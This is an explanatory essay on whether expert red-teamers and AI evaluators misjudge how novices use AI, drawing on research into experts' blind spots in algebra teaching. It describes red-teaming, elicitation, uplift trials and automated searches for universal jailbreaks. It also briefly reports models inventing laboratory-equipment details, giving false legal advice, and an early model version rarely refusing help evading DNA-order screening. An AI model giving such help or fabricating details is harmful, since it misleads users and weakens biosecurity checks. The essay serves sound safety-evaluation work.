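# Do expert evaluators and red-teamers miss how novices use AI systems?

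## How AI systems are tested for harmful and unreliable behaviour, and by whom

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Almost anyone can use them, on almost any subject, and an answer can do damage by being wrong or by giving someone accurate help with something terrible. The companies that develop these models test for both problems before release, as do government institutes and independent research groups. For the gravest risks, such as biological weapons, they rely heavily on specialists in the field.

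A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, often with dangerous uses in mind. Safety testers also want to know who could access harmful content. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper by Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, distinguishes between how easily a normal user and a bad actor can reach such content.

### Three kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that is the same for every model. People write the questions in advance, a script sends hundreds or thousands of them to the model, and a program scores the replies, sometimes using a second AI model as the judge. ML Commons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released a trial version of such a test in April 2024. According to Ofcom, it had more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and an AI tool made by Meta marked the replies.

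Biology tests tend to use material from specialists. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test based on 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the result is to support the hypothesis. Models' scores are also often compared with those of specialists. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test that includes images, experts averaged 22% and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. (A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a release.) SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, also compares models with human experts, though the experts often answer only some of the questions.

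A standalone score comes from giving test questions directly to the model, without a user who has to work out what to ask and might misread the reply. It measures how well the model answers questions framed by someone who knows the field.

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly, so that the developer can fix the fault. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank has to decide which attack it fears most, because a burglar and a con artist need different tools. AI testers make the equivalent decision in a threat model, which describes the system, the people using or attacking it, and the harm that might follow. The testers then type whatever they think might work, read the reply and adjust the next attempt. People or, often, AI systems then judge which of the resulting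 conversations contain faults. CSET surveyed red-teaming tools and found that more than half of those that run tests use AI to score the results, and that no tool explicitly provides for human scoring.

Red-teaming can also be automated. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of asking that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. But people still decide much of what gets tested. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that the company can turn its human red-teamers' findings into automated tests for later models. Tests made this way will not include approaches that no red-teamer tried.

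Much of the skill in red-teaming is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's behaviour or ability through the way one asks and follows up. A model that refuses a blunt request may answer an indirect one, and a vague first reply may become precise after three follow-up questions. Testers also make elicitation easier. For most of its human-run biology and chemistry exercises, Anthropic gave participants a version of the model without safeguards, along with web search and research tools. This is a sensible way to find out the most a model can do, but it differs from the product a member of the public would use.

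In a trial with human users, researchers recruit participants, assign them at random to work with or without the AI system, and give everyone the same task. The group without it can usually still search the internet. Participants with the system write their own questions and decide for themselves which replies to trust. Specialists then assess each participant's work, such as a plan, a diagnosis or a laboratory culture, by grading it against a marking scheme or checking whether it worked.

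Such a trial produces an assisted score, which is how well people do on the task with the model's help. Uplift is how much better they do with the model than with other resources, usually the internet. If 20 in 100 people finish a task with the internet alone and 35 in 100 finish it with the model, the assisted score is 35% and the uplift is 15 percentage points. The model might well score 90% on the same material by itself, but neither the assisted score nor the uplift can be worked out from that result.

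The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes three uses. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, without comparing human performance. Anthropic's expert red-teaming uses the term in another sense, with specialists rating a model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two of the chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. These ratings are specialists' opinions of how useful the model is, and are not based on observing beginners work with and without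 it.

Trials can reveal things that benchmarks cannot record. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a 2025 paper on one such trial, reports that the model gave volunteers invented details about the laboratory's equipment, which badly confused them. The researchers argue that a record of how people used the system should count for as much as the numerical results.

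But trials are slow and awkward to run. Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the result would be unlikely to change its assessment. Its April 2026 system card did include two, one on a virology protocol and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. The comparison group is also a problem, because search engines now build AI into their results and people in the "without AI" group may still get some help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, raises this problem and also asks evaluators who recruit "novices" to define the term.

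### Two skills in the word "expert"

Evaluators and red-teamers need to distinguish knowledge of a field from skill at getting results from AI, because the word "expert" is used for both and a person can have one without the other. For example, if four people ask a chatbot about a car's squealing brakes, one might know about cars and be skilled with AI, one might only know about cars, one might only be skilled with AI, and one might be neither.

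A mechanic who uses AI every day asks a chatbot about a brake problem. She gives the model of car, the mileage and a photograph, asks for the likely causes in order, and checks the answer against what she knows. A second mechanic, who has never used a chatbot, types four words and gets a generic reply telling him to grease the pads. He knows to grease the backs of the pads and never the face that grips the disc, so the poor answer does him no harm. An office worker who uses AI all day but knows nothing about cars writes a long, careful question, presses for detail and gets a much fuller answer, but she probably won't notice any mistake in it. A fourth person, who knows neither cars nor chatbots, types the same four words as the second mechanic, gets the same reply, and greases the wrong side of the pads.

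A domain expert is someone with advanced training in the field being tested, whether or not they use AI well. A novice is someone with little training in that field, so the office worker is a novice despite being very good with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also treats these as separate distinctions, one between novices and expert practitioners and the other between users new to AI and those familiar with it.

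Anthropic compared experts in plant disease with general microbiologists in an exercise on defending against an imaginary engineered crop disease. It paired each of five PhD biologists, two of them plant-disease experts, with a language-model specialist and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence. The plant-disease teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best microbiologist team beat one of the plant-disease teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task impossible without the model.

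Anthropic reported similar reactions from a larger exercise with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model, according to figures quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The highest-rated report nonetheless came from a team of experts on phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Results like these suggest that people skilled with models can use them to make up for much of the specialist knowledge they lack. But the "generalists" in the crop-disease exercise held doctorates in biology, so it would be a stretch to apply the finding to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

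### Two harms that pull in opposite directions

The people safety testers worry about also have different aims. One is the malicious novice, who wants to hurt others, doesn't know how and might learn from a model. Anthropic sets its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons with this kind of novice in mind, though the novice may know a fair amount of science. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it.

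The other is an ordinary user with no bad intentions who gets a wrong or damaging answer. CSET's example is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to people with no legal background, who may not know that AI makes things up. They act on the advice and may face fines or sanctions for submitting false information to a court.

A bad result in a test of medical advice is nearly the opposite of a bad result in a test for weapons misuse. A finding that novices get little of use from a model is therefore alarming about medicine but reassuring about weapons. If a model confidently gives a would-be poisoner the wrong recipe, the mistake may protect other people. The same kind of mistake is harmful when a worried parent asks what dose of a medicine to give.

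Developers also test for problems that ordinary users face, though not always with real people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a health benchmark and a set of mental-health tests that use simulated users instead of real ones.

### Why developers recruit domain experts

One good reason to use specialists is that graders must recognise dangerous or false answers, which laypeople often can't do. Anthropic's reviewers found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. An untrained reader couldn't tell a guessed dose from a real one. Anthropic also observed that users who know how to challenge the model's recommendations catch more of its errors, while other users carry those errors into their plans. Ofcom warns that reviewers with little experience may miss or misjudge harmful content. In 2024 OpenAI expected the problem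 to grow, since people will need to know more to judge the output of more capable models.

Specialists also know which tasks matter. Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and failure at any of several can end the attempt. A virologist can tell which steps are hard and which ones any competent student could look up, and so can keep trivia out of a test. Subject knowledge also helps testers question a model. When Anthropic had its own science fellows try to design a harmful agent, the fellows found they needed their expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

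Red-teaming can itself produce dangerous information, which OpenAI says calls for strict control of access. This is also a practical reason to use a small group of vetted professionals rather than a large sample of the public.

Recent statements about who does the testing fit this reasoning. OpenAI said it chose its outside red-teamers for their knowledge of the natural sciences, cybersecurity, regional politics or languages, and for GPT-5.6 it credited "expert humans and external testers". According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the staff who examined the model by hand had expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics. Anthropic's panels for chemical and biological risks, by contrast, contained "domain experts and non-experts", and the company also pays crowd workers, people who do small online tasks, for some safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

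Short testing periods also favour expert testers over novices. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on November 13, four days before the public release. It had enough time to find an important fault, which OpenAI corrected: an early version, with one layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Recruiting, briefing and observing a few hundred beginners on that schedule seems infeasible.

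None of this shows that specialists are good at predicting what beginners will do. CSET reports that organisers judge human testers' expertise by their education, career, research impact and reputation, but a person could have all of these without having watched a novice attempt a task in years. Studies of algebra teaching found that people with more mathematical training could be worse at judging what pupils find hard. Specialists who test AI systems may make the same mistake about people who know little about the field, and so overlook how those people will be harmed or cause harm. Where the tests have missed something, the specialists may have been unable to see it, or nobody may have asked them to look.

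## The expert blind spot in mathematics teaching

In *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning* (2000), Nathan and Koedinger asked American teachers and education researchers which algebra problems students would find hard, and compared their predictions with what students could do. Many were wrong in the same direction.

Their group later proposed an explanation called the expert blind spot. The hypothesis is that people with advanced knowledge of a subject judge learners by the way the subject is organised, and so misjudge what beginners find easy or hard. This differs from the curse of knowledge, in which people who know something overestimate how much others know or can do. A teacher can estimate fairly well how many students will struggle and still be wrong about which problems they will fail to solve.

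### One calculation written six ways

Nathan and Koedinger wrote the same problem in three forms. The first was a story problem like this one: Ted, a waiter, worked for 6 hours and made $66 in tips. His wages and tips together came to $81.90. What is his hourly wage? The second was a word equation without the story, in which some number is multiplied by 6, 66 is added, and the result is 81.90. The third was the symbolic equation x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. The researchers counted all three as algebra, and in each the unknown comes before the multiplying and adding, so a student can't solve the problem by carrying out the steps in the order given.

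Three more versions reverse the calculation. Ted takes his $81.90, subtracts the $66 in tips and divides by 6 to find his wage, or (81.90 – 66) / 6 = x. The researchers counted these as arithmetic because the unknown comes at the end and the student only has to follow instructions. All six versions use the same numbers and have the same answer, $2.65, so any difference in how well students do must come from the wording or the position of the unknown.

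Schools teach students to solve the algebra version by writing 6x + 66 = 81.90, subtracting 66 from both sides to get 6x = 15.90, and dividing both sides by 6 to get x = 2.65.

Many students instead used a method the researchers called unwinding. They started with the $81.90 Ted ended up with, subtracted the $66 in tips to get $15.90, and divided that by 6 hours to get $2.65 an hour. This in effect turns the algebra problem into the arithmetic one. The calculations are the same as in the algebra, but the student never has to write an x or keep an equation balanced, and the result of each step is a meaningful amount of money.

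Other students guessed and tested. At $2 an hour Ted would have $78, which is too little, and at $3 he would have $84, which is too much. A wage of $2.50 gives $81, and a few more tries get to $2.65. This method is slow, but it checks each guess along the way. It can also fail, as it did for one student working on a different problem, who looked for a number that would make 66.40 when added to 25, never found it, and apparently forgot about the multiplication that also needed undoing.

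### What the students could do

The researchers tested 76 students at an urban high school near the end of the school year, and another 171 a year later. All were finishing Algebra I, the standard first algebra course, or had taken it the year before. The figures are the percentages of problems the students solved correctly.

| | Story problem | Word equation | Symbolic equation |
|---|---|---|---|
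| Arithmetic, first group (76) | 73% | 67% | 53% |
| Algebra, first group (76) | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Arithmetic, second group (171) | 80% | 74% | 56% |
| Algebra, second group (171) | 60% | 48% | 29% |

Symbolic equations were the hardest form in every row. Students did about as well on algebra in words as they did on arithmetic in symbols. Word equations have no story, but students still found them easier than symbolic equations, so a familiar setting can't be the whole explanation. Koedinger and Nathan (2004), in *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, also reject the idea that the advantage comes simply from students' knowledge of everyday situations. Much of the difficulty seems to come from reading and handling the notation.

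The first group's written work shows that students used unwinding on more than half of the algebra story problems, and either unwinding or guess-and-test on more than half of the algebra word equations. They left 30% of the symbolic algebra equations blank, more than twice the rate for any other type of problem. Both informal methods produced a right answer about 70% of the time, compared with about half the time for manipulating symbols. These rates show that the informal methods were good enough to rely on, but they don't prove that any particular student would have done better by unwinding, because students chose their own methods and the ones who manipulated symbols may have been working on harder-looking problems.

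The student result has held up in the one replication listed in FORRT's *The Real Story Behind Story Problems*, an entry in an online register of replications. In that 2011 study, by Booth and Koedinger, every group of students again did better on problems stated in words. Koedinger worked on both studies, so the replication was not fully independent.

### What the teachers and researchers expected

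Nathan and Koedinger recruited 67 mathematics teachers at a summer workshop in 1995. The teachers came from one southeastern state and taught grades 7 to 12, roughly ages 12 to 18. Each teacher ranked twelve problems, two of each type, from easiest to hardest for their own students. Thirty-five mathematics education researchers from an online discussion group about algebra also ranked six problems for students mostly in ninth grade, aged 14 or 15.

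Most teachers (84%) and most researchers (66%) correctly and consistently ranked arithmetic as easier than algebra. They did much worse at judging how a problem's form affected its difficulty. More than 76% of the teachers ranked the algebra story problems and word equations as harder than everything else, but the students had the most trouble with the algebra equations in symbols. Only 8 of the 67 teachers consistently ranked symbolic equations as harder than problems in words.

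*Confronting Teachersʼ Beliefs About Studentsʼ Algebra Development* (Nathan, 2004) gives a stronger version of this result, stating that 76% of the teachers expected symbolic equations to be the easiest. In the original paper, 76% is the share of teachers who wrongly thought that algebra in words was the hardest. Only 42% consistently ranked symbolic equations as easier than word equations, and 49% as easier than story problems.

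The researchers did a little better. About 23% consistently ranked symbols as harder than words, compared with 12% of the teachers, though that is still low for people with a professional interest in how students learn algebra. Nearly half correctly expected symbols to be harder than words in arithmetic but wrongly expected them to be easier in algebra.

Nathan and Koedinger call the underlying belief the symbol precedence view. It holds that students first learn to work with symbols and then to apply them to word problems. If this were right, few students would be able to solve the word problems but not the matching equations. The researchers sorted students by the types of problem they could solve and found many who could solve only the word problems. In the first group, 27 students fitted only a words-first order of learning and 5 fitted only a symbols-first order. In the second group,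 the numbers were 86 and 14. Nearly all the others fitted both.

The teachers therefore misjudged how students would reach an answer. High school teachers in a later study explained that a word problem has to be turned into an equation before anyone can solve it, so it takes more work than the equation alone. That is true for someone who uses algebra, but it overlooks students who unwind the problem and never need the equation. An expert can know every step of the standard method, correctly judge that a beginner will fail at it, and wrongly conclude that the beginner will fail at the task. If the finding carries over to specialists who test AI systems, this error would matter most.

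### Whether more mathematics makes the predictions worse

Many teachers could share a mistake for reasons unrelated to expertise, so Nathan and Koedinger (2000) compared teachers with different amounts of mathematical training. In *An Investigation of Teachers' Beliefs of Students' Algebra Development*, they gave the ranking task to 105 elementary, middle and high school teachers. High school teachers were the most likely to hold the symbol precedence view and made the poorest predictions, while middle school teachers made the best.

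Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, in *Expert Blind Spot*, measured the gap using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The 30 middle school teachers scored 0.73 against the students' results, equivalent to putting 13 of the 15 pairs of problem types in the right order. The 39 high school teachers scored 0, having reasoned that symbolic problems would be easiest because these were "pure math". The middle school teachers, who had studied less mathematics after leaving school, thought students would invent workable methods of their own.

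The elementary teachers' results complicate this apparently strong support for the hypothesis. They usually have the least mathematical training of the three groups, so they should have predicted best, but they came somewhere in the middle. Middle school teachers may have done well because they teach children who are just starting algebra, and high school teachers may have had older, more practised students in mind when they ranked the problems. Comparing teachers from different kinds of school can't separate these possibilities.

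Trainee teachers offer a cleaner comparison because few of them have years of teaching experience. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, gave the ranking task to 48 trainee secondary school teachers. Those who knew more advanced mathematics were more likely to think students must master equations before they can solve word equations and story problems. This held regardless of the trainees' programme or what they planned to teach.

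Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, reports some of that study's figures alongside his own replication. Both studies compared each trainee's ranking with a perfect symbols-first ranking, which puts the three arithmetic problems before the three algebra problems and ranks the symbolic equation as the easiest in each group. The average correlation was 0.72 for 16 trainees with advanced mathematics and 0.48 for 13 with little.

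An average correlation of 0.48 with the symbols-first order is compatible with little or no blind spot. A trainee who ranked all the arithmetic before all the algebra, but ranked the symbolic equation as the hardest of each three, would show no preference for symbols. That ranking would still correlate at 0.54 with the symbols-first order, because both put arithmetic first.

Lo tested 40 trainees at a university in the American Midwest. He split them at the middle score on a ten-question algebra test rather than by the number of courses they had taken. The replication reproduced the gap, which was wider than in the original study. The average correlation was 0.86 for the high scorers and 0.42 for the low scorers.

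By Lo's count, 18 of the 20 high scorers fitted the symbols-first order, but so did 11 of the 20 low scorers, so the blind spot did not neatly separate experts from non-experts. His criterion was generous, because he counted a trainee as fitting if the margin of error around their correlation included a value of about 0.76. He also removed two outliers from the high-scoring group before comparing it with the original study. Two was also the number of high scorers who had not fitted the pattern. Most of the future secondary mathematics teachers scored above the middle and most of the future elementary teachers below it, so knowledge of algebra was again tied to the kind of teaching people had chosen. Lo did not test any school students and relied on the earlier results for what students find hard.

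One of the high scorers whom Lo interviewed knew algebra well and still expected students to do better with problems stated in words. His approach to teaching, as Lo describes it, was based on students' responses, while that of a high scorer with the blind spot centred on knowledge. Nathan and colleagues see something similar in Grossman's 1990 case studies of six English teachers, all of whom knew literature well. Asked to choose readings for an imaginary ninth-grade class, the three who had trained as teachers took 22% from the literary canon and the rest from books written for adolescents. The three without that training took 72% from the canon. These samples are too small to show much, but they suggest that knowing a subject causes a blind spot mainly when a person knows little about how beginners approach it.

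### When teachers predict well and badly

Teachers' accuracy also depends on what they are predicting. *Middle School Mathematics Teachers' Knowledge of Students' Understanding of Core Algebraic Concepts* (Asquith, Stephens and colleagues, 2007) compared predictions from interviews with 20 middle school teachers with the written answers of 373 students in the same district.

One question asked students what n stands for in 2n + 3. A good answer is that n can be any number. In sixth grade, 46% of students gave that kind of answer, and the teachers had predicted 44%. In seventh grade, 63% did, compared with a predicted 62%, and in eighth grade, 76% did, compared with a predicted 81%.

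Another question was what the equals sign means in 3 + 4 = 7. Many children take it as an instruction to work out the answer. Algebra requires them to see that the two sides are the same, since that is why doing the same thing to both sides is allowed. The teachers greatly overestimated how many students would explain the sign as meaning "the same as". They predicted that 53% of sixth-graders would, but 29% did. The predicted and actual figures were 73% and 37% in seventh grade, and 62% and 44% in eighth. One sixth-grade teacher expected every student to get it right, because she had never had one who didn't know what the sign meant.

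The teachers could describe the misunderstanding well when the interviewer asked about it, but they misjudged how common it is. Loughborough University similarly says in a blog post on mathematics teaching that most experienced teachers know the common misconceptions, but that predicting how a whole class will divide among them is much harder. The teachers also rarely saw where the misunderstanding would cause trouble. When asked about a problem in which it helps to notice that subtracting 9 from both sides of an equation changes nothing, only two of the 20 mentioned that students might misread the equals sign.

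A likely reason for this is that children use the equals sign correctly for years without anyone asking them what it means, whereas a letter in place of a number is new, so teachers watch for confusion about it. Advanced training in mathematics doesn't explain the result, because most of these teachers had degrees in elementary education, and those who reported when they last took a mathematics course had done so at least ten years earlier. Teachers who are good at predicting one difficulty can evidently be poor at predicting another in the same subject, so general experience with beginners doesn't guarantee that a teacher will foresee a particular difficulty.

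### Expertise or the textbook

The most serious rival explanation is that teachers were repeating the order of their textbooks. Nathan and Koedinger examined two textbook series that the teachers' school district had adopted. Both teach symbolic arithmetic before arithmetic story problems, then algebraic notation and the rules for manipulating it before algebra story problems, which students solve by first translating them into equations. The teachers' ranking agreed more closely with this order (a tau of 0.87) than with the students' performance (0.61). Teachers who have used such a book for years might well assume that later material is harder.

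Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Many of the researchers ranked symbols as harder than words in arithmetic, contrary to the textbook order, so they weren't simply repeating it. Nathan and Petrosino's trainees had hardly begun to teach from textbooks, yet they differed according to how much mathematics they had studied. But people who have taken more mathematics courses have also spent more years learning from books that put symbols first, and none of these studies separates the effect of expertise from the effect of that exposure.

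Nathan and Koedinger also suggest that teachers and textbook authors may share a picture of how mathematics is built up. If so, textbooks reflect the same blind spot. Nathan and colleagues give the example of the "New Math" of the 1950s, in which academics reorganised American school mathematics around set theory and number theory, the concepts that structure the subject at university. They blame its failure on mathematicians who couldn't see what beginners would struggle with. Critics at the time also complained that teachers lacked proper preparation, so the episode is weak evidence for any single cause.

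According to Lo, Nathan and Petrosino argue that the experts' rankings suggest they were relying on a theory of how people learn, rather than simply assuming that others would find a problem as easy as they did. The experts ranked a short equation as easier than the matching story. People who are good at mathematics find the two about equally easy, so experts going by their own experience should have ranked them about the same.

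This theory may change quickly. Nathan ran a one-morning workshop for five high school teachers, showing them other people's rankings, students' written work and the results of the informal methods. The average correlation between the teachers' rankings and the symbols-first order fell from 0.70 before the workshop to 0.13 when they ranked problems again about a month later. The teachers were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and the workshop had more or less given them the answer. Even so, they were probably able to see the informal methods all along but may never have had a reason to look at them.

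In all of these studies, participants ranked problems or predicted answers. None of the studies measured whether teachers with the blind spot taught any worse in the classroom. Nathan and Koedinger worry that such a teacher might keep story problems from a struggling student who could have solved them, which is plausible, but they didn't observe it. The student results came from one urban high school, while the 67 teachers ranked problems for their own classes in cities, suburbs and rural areas. The story problems were also unusually helpful because they state each operation in turn, while many word problems leave the student to work out what to do.

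The experts' expectation was initially reasonable. Some earlier research had found that students did better on plain calculations than on word problems, and one study found that Brazilian children did better on problems with a practical setting but did not find the same general advantage among American children. Informal methods also have limits. In another study, middle school students did better with stories when a problem had one operation, and better with symbols when it had two operations and negative numbers. A teacher would be right to expect students to need algebra when the unknown appears twice, as in 6x + 66 = 8x + 50, because unwinding requires a finished total to work back from.

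## Other evidence on how experts judge novices

The teachers in Nathan and Koedinger's studies judged only algebra, in which textbooks put symbols first, so their mistake might be specific to that subject. Psychologists and economists have studied similar judgements about company earnings, tapped tunes, practical tasks and trivia questions. People who know more usually expect too much of people who know less, as the curse of knowledge predicts. Far fewer researchers have checked whether experts also misjudge which things beginners find hardest, as the algebra teachers did.

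### Expecting too much

Economists often assume that someone with inside information can work out what everyone else believes. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, tested that assumption with real money. They gave 51 business students reports on eight little-known companies, including each company's earnings up to 1979, and asked them to forecast the earnings for 1980. Two months later they showed other students the same reports with the true 1980 figure added. These students traded an asset that paid out the first group's average forecast. Only that forecast affected the payout, so anyone who let the true figure influence the price they paid stood to lose money.

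It influenced prices anyway. Camerer and colleagues describe an informed person's estimate of the uninformed forecast as a mixture:

estimate = w × true figure + (1 − w) × uninformed forecast

The value of w is 0 for someone who ignores the true figure and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody knows it. If the first group forecast earnings of $2 a share and the company actually earned $3, a trader who guesses that the forecast was $2.60 has a w of 0.6. Prices in the experiment settled at levels that implied a w between 0 and 1. Another 31 students, who never saw the true figures, guessed the first group's forecasts without any consistent bias, so the traders' bias came from knowing the true figures.

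The researchers also gave the guessing task to 32 students who worked alone and earned money for accuracy. Thirteen of them learned the right answer after every guess, but they did no better than the rest. Trading in a market cut the bias by about half, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Traders with less bias seemed to know this, and they traded slightly more often.

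Feedback may help experts who judge beginners more than it helped these students. The true figure was above the forecast for some companies and below it for others, so a student who had guessed too high on one company couldn't correct the next guess just by aiming lower. An expert who always overestimates beginners could improve by lowering every estimate.

A much simpler experiment found a larger error. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, had people choose from a list of 25 well-known songs, such as "Happy Birthday to You", and tap out the rhythm for a listener to identify. The tappers thought that listeners would identify about half of the songs, but they identified only one in 40. Tappers hear the tune in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only the taps, which leave out most of what makes a song recognisable. The result shows how badly people can misjudge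 what a listener has to go on. It is limited evidence about the effects of years of study, because the tappers needed no special training to know the songs.

Pamela Hinds (1999) asked experts, people with some experience and beginners to predict how long a beginner would take to complete a complex task. In a second study, she created the differences in expertise herself. In both studies, people with more expertise made worse predictions and underestimated how long beginners would take. The second study makes it harder to attribute this result to the kind of person who becomes an expert. Her results suggested that people with an intermediate amount of experience may predict best.

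According to OpenSesame, a company that sells online training, Hinds also tried to correct the experts by telling them to think back to when they were learning the skill and by giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither helped. The company concludes that experts can't ignore what they know however hard they try, but two failed remedies are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Experts can learn from a list of common problems what can go wrong, but they still have to guess how many beginners will have each problem and how much time it will take them. Similarly, the teachers who could describe pupils' confusion about the equals sign badly underestimated how common it was.

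Other attempts to correct this bias have also failed. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which people did no better after being explicitly warned about the bias or told to concentrate on the other person's point of view. Rewards and penalties did not remove it from accounting decisions either.

One version of the effect has not held up well. In a task devised by Birch and Bloom (2007), a girl leaves her violin in one container and her sister moves it to another while she is out. People who knew where the violin had gone were more inclined to say that the girl would look there, although she could not have known. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the task and concluded that the true effect was much smaller than first reported. Adults can evidently keep track of what someone else has or hasn't seen when the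 situation is that simple. Estimating how a stranger will cope with an unfamiliar task is harder, and the evidence for a bias there is stronger.

### Good rankings and bad totals

Teachers look much more accurate in research that compares their judgements of their own pupils with the pupils' test results. *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, 2012) combined 75 such studies and found an average correlation of 0.63. An earlier review by Hoge and Coladarci (1989) found a typical correlation of 0.66. If judgements and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 means that a teacher who compares two pupils picks the one who scored higher about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

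These figures do not rule out that experts misjudge beginners, because a correlation measures only whether high predictions go with high results. If five pupils score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a test and their teacher predicted 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though every prediction is 30 points too high. The teacher has made an error of level, which means expecting beginners as a group to do much better or worse than they do. An error of order is a mistake about which tasks or methods beginners find easier than others, and a person can make either error without the other.

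The reviews also concern the order of pupils, whereas Nathan and Koedinger asked about the order of problems. A teacher can learn from last term's marks which pupils are stronger without finding out how they solve equations, and so might rank the whole class correctly but still believe that story problems are harder than symbolic ones. Teachers have also known these pupils for months, while a specialist predicting how strangers will do has no marks to go on. The correlation of 0.63 therefore probably overstates how well that specialist would rank them.

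Tullis and Feder measured both how accurately people estimated the level of other people's knowledge and how well they ordered questions by difficulty. In their first experiment, 131 university students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated what percentage of other students would know each answer without having studied it. They went through all the questions three times. An earlier group of 100 students from the same pool had answered the questions without any help, which gave the actual percentage for each question.

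| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the students answered correctly | 43% | 81% | 88% |
| Their average estimate for other students | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Correlation between estimates and true difficulty | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The true average was 44%, so the students overestimated their peers by 9 percentage points at the start and by 12 or 13 after two extra rounds of study. They ranked the questions moderately well throughout, though slightly less well by the end.

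A second experiment separated the effect of learning from the effect of repetition by withholding the answers to half of the questions. Students increasingly overestimated how many people would succeed, but only on the questions whose answers they had learned. Their ranking of the questions by how hard other people would find them deteriorated about equally in both halves, so growing knowledge can't have been the main reason. Overall, students ranked the questions better when they had seen the answers, probably because an obscure answer is a sign of a hard question.

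This counts against any simple claim that knowledge impairs judgement. It does not contradict the algebra studies, because an algebra problem can be solved in several ways, including by an elaborate standard method that people learn, whereas the only way to answer a trivia question, such as naming a capital city, is to know the answer.

### Why knowledge gets in the way

People who have practised a task for years may find it hard to describe its steps. A learner driver thinks about the clutch, the gear lever and the mirror in turn, but after some years she changes gear automatically and may struggle to describe the sequence. Nathan and colleagues point to research in which experts and beginners talked through a task as they did it. Beginners work one step at a time and can report the steps from memory, while experts perform some of them automatically and have less to report. An expert who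 estimates a task's difficulty by recalling what it involves may therefore leave out the steps that will slow a beginner down.

Experts may not notice the omission. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that people with more expertise were more confident that they could explain how things work, but were surprised by the limits of their understanding after writing a full explanation. People with more education judged themselves accurately on most subjects but were overconfident about topics related to their field of study. Asking specialists whether they could explain everything a beginner needs to know is therefore a poor substitute for having them write the explanation and giving it to a beginner.

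Experts also group information into larger units, which psychologists call chunks. In the classic demonstration, Chase and Simon (1973) showed chess players a position from a real game for a few seconds. A master could put most of the pieces back where they had been, while a beginner could place only a few. The master's advantage largely disappeared when the pieces stood at random, because the master had been remembering familiar groups of pieces and random positions contain very few of them. Chunks make instructions look shorter to experts than they are. A cook reads "make a roux" as one step, but someone who has never cooked needs to know that a roux is flour stirred into melted fat, how much of each to use, how hot the pan should be and what the roux looks like when it is ready. A novice can go wrong on any of these, so a cook who counts one step will underestimate both how long novices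 take and how often they fail.

The usual explanation of the curse of knowledge is anchoring. People guess what someone else knows by starting from what they know themselves, and they adjust too little for the difference. The traders' estimates fit this, since they fell between the true figure and the forecast the traders were trying to guess. Camerer and colleagues also show how knowing the answer can change how a person reads the evidence. The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, mentioned that an acquisition had cut its 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and would probably matter less in 1980. Earnings then rose by about 30 cents. To someone who knows that, the remark about the acquisition looks like an obvious clue, and it is easy to assume that the forecasters used it, but for them it was one sentence in a page of figures.

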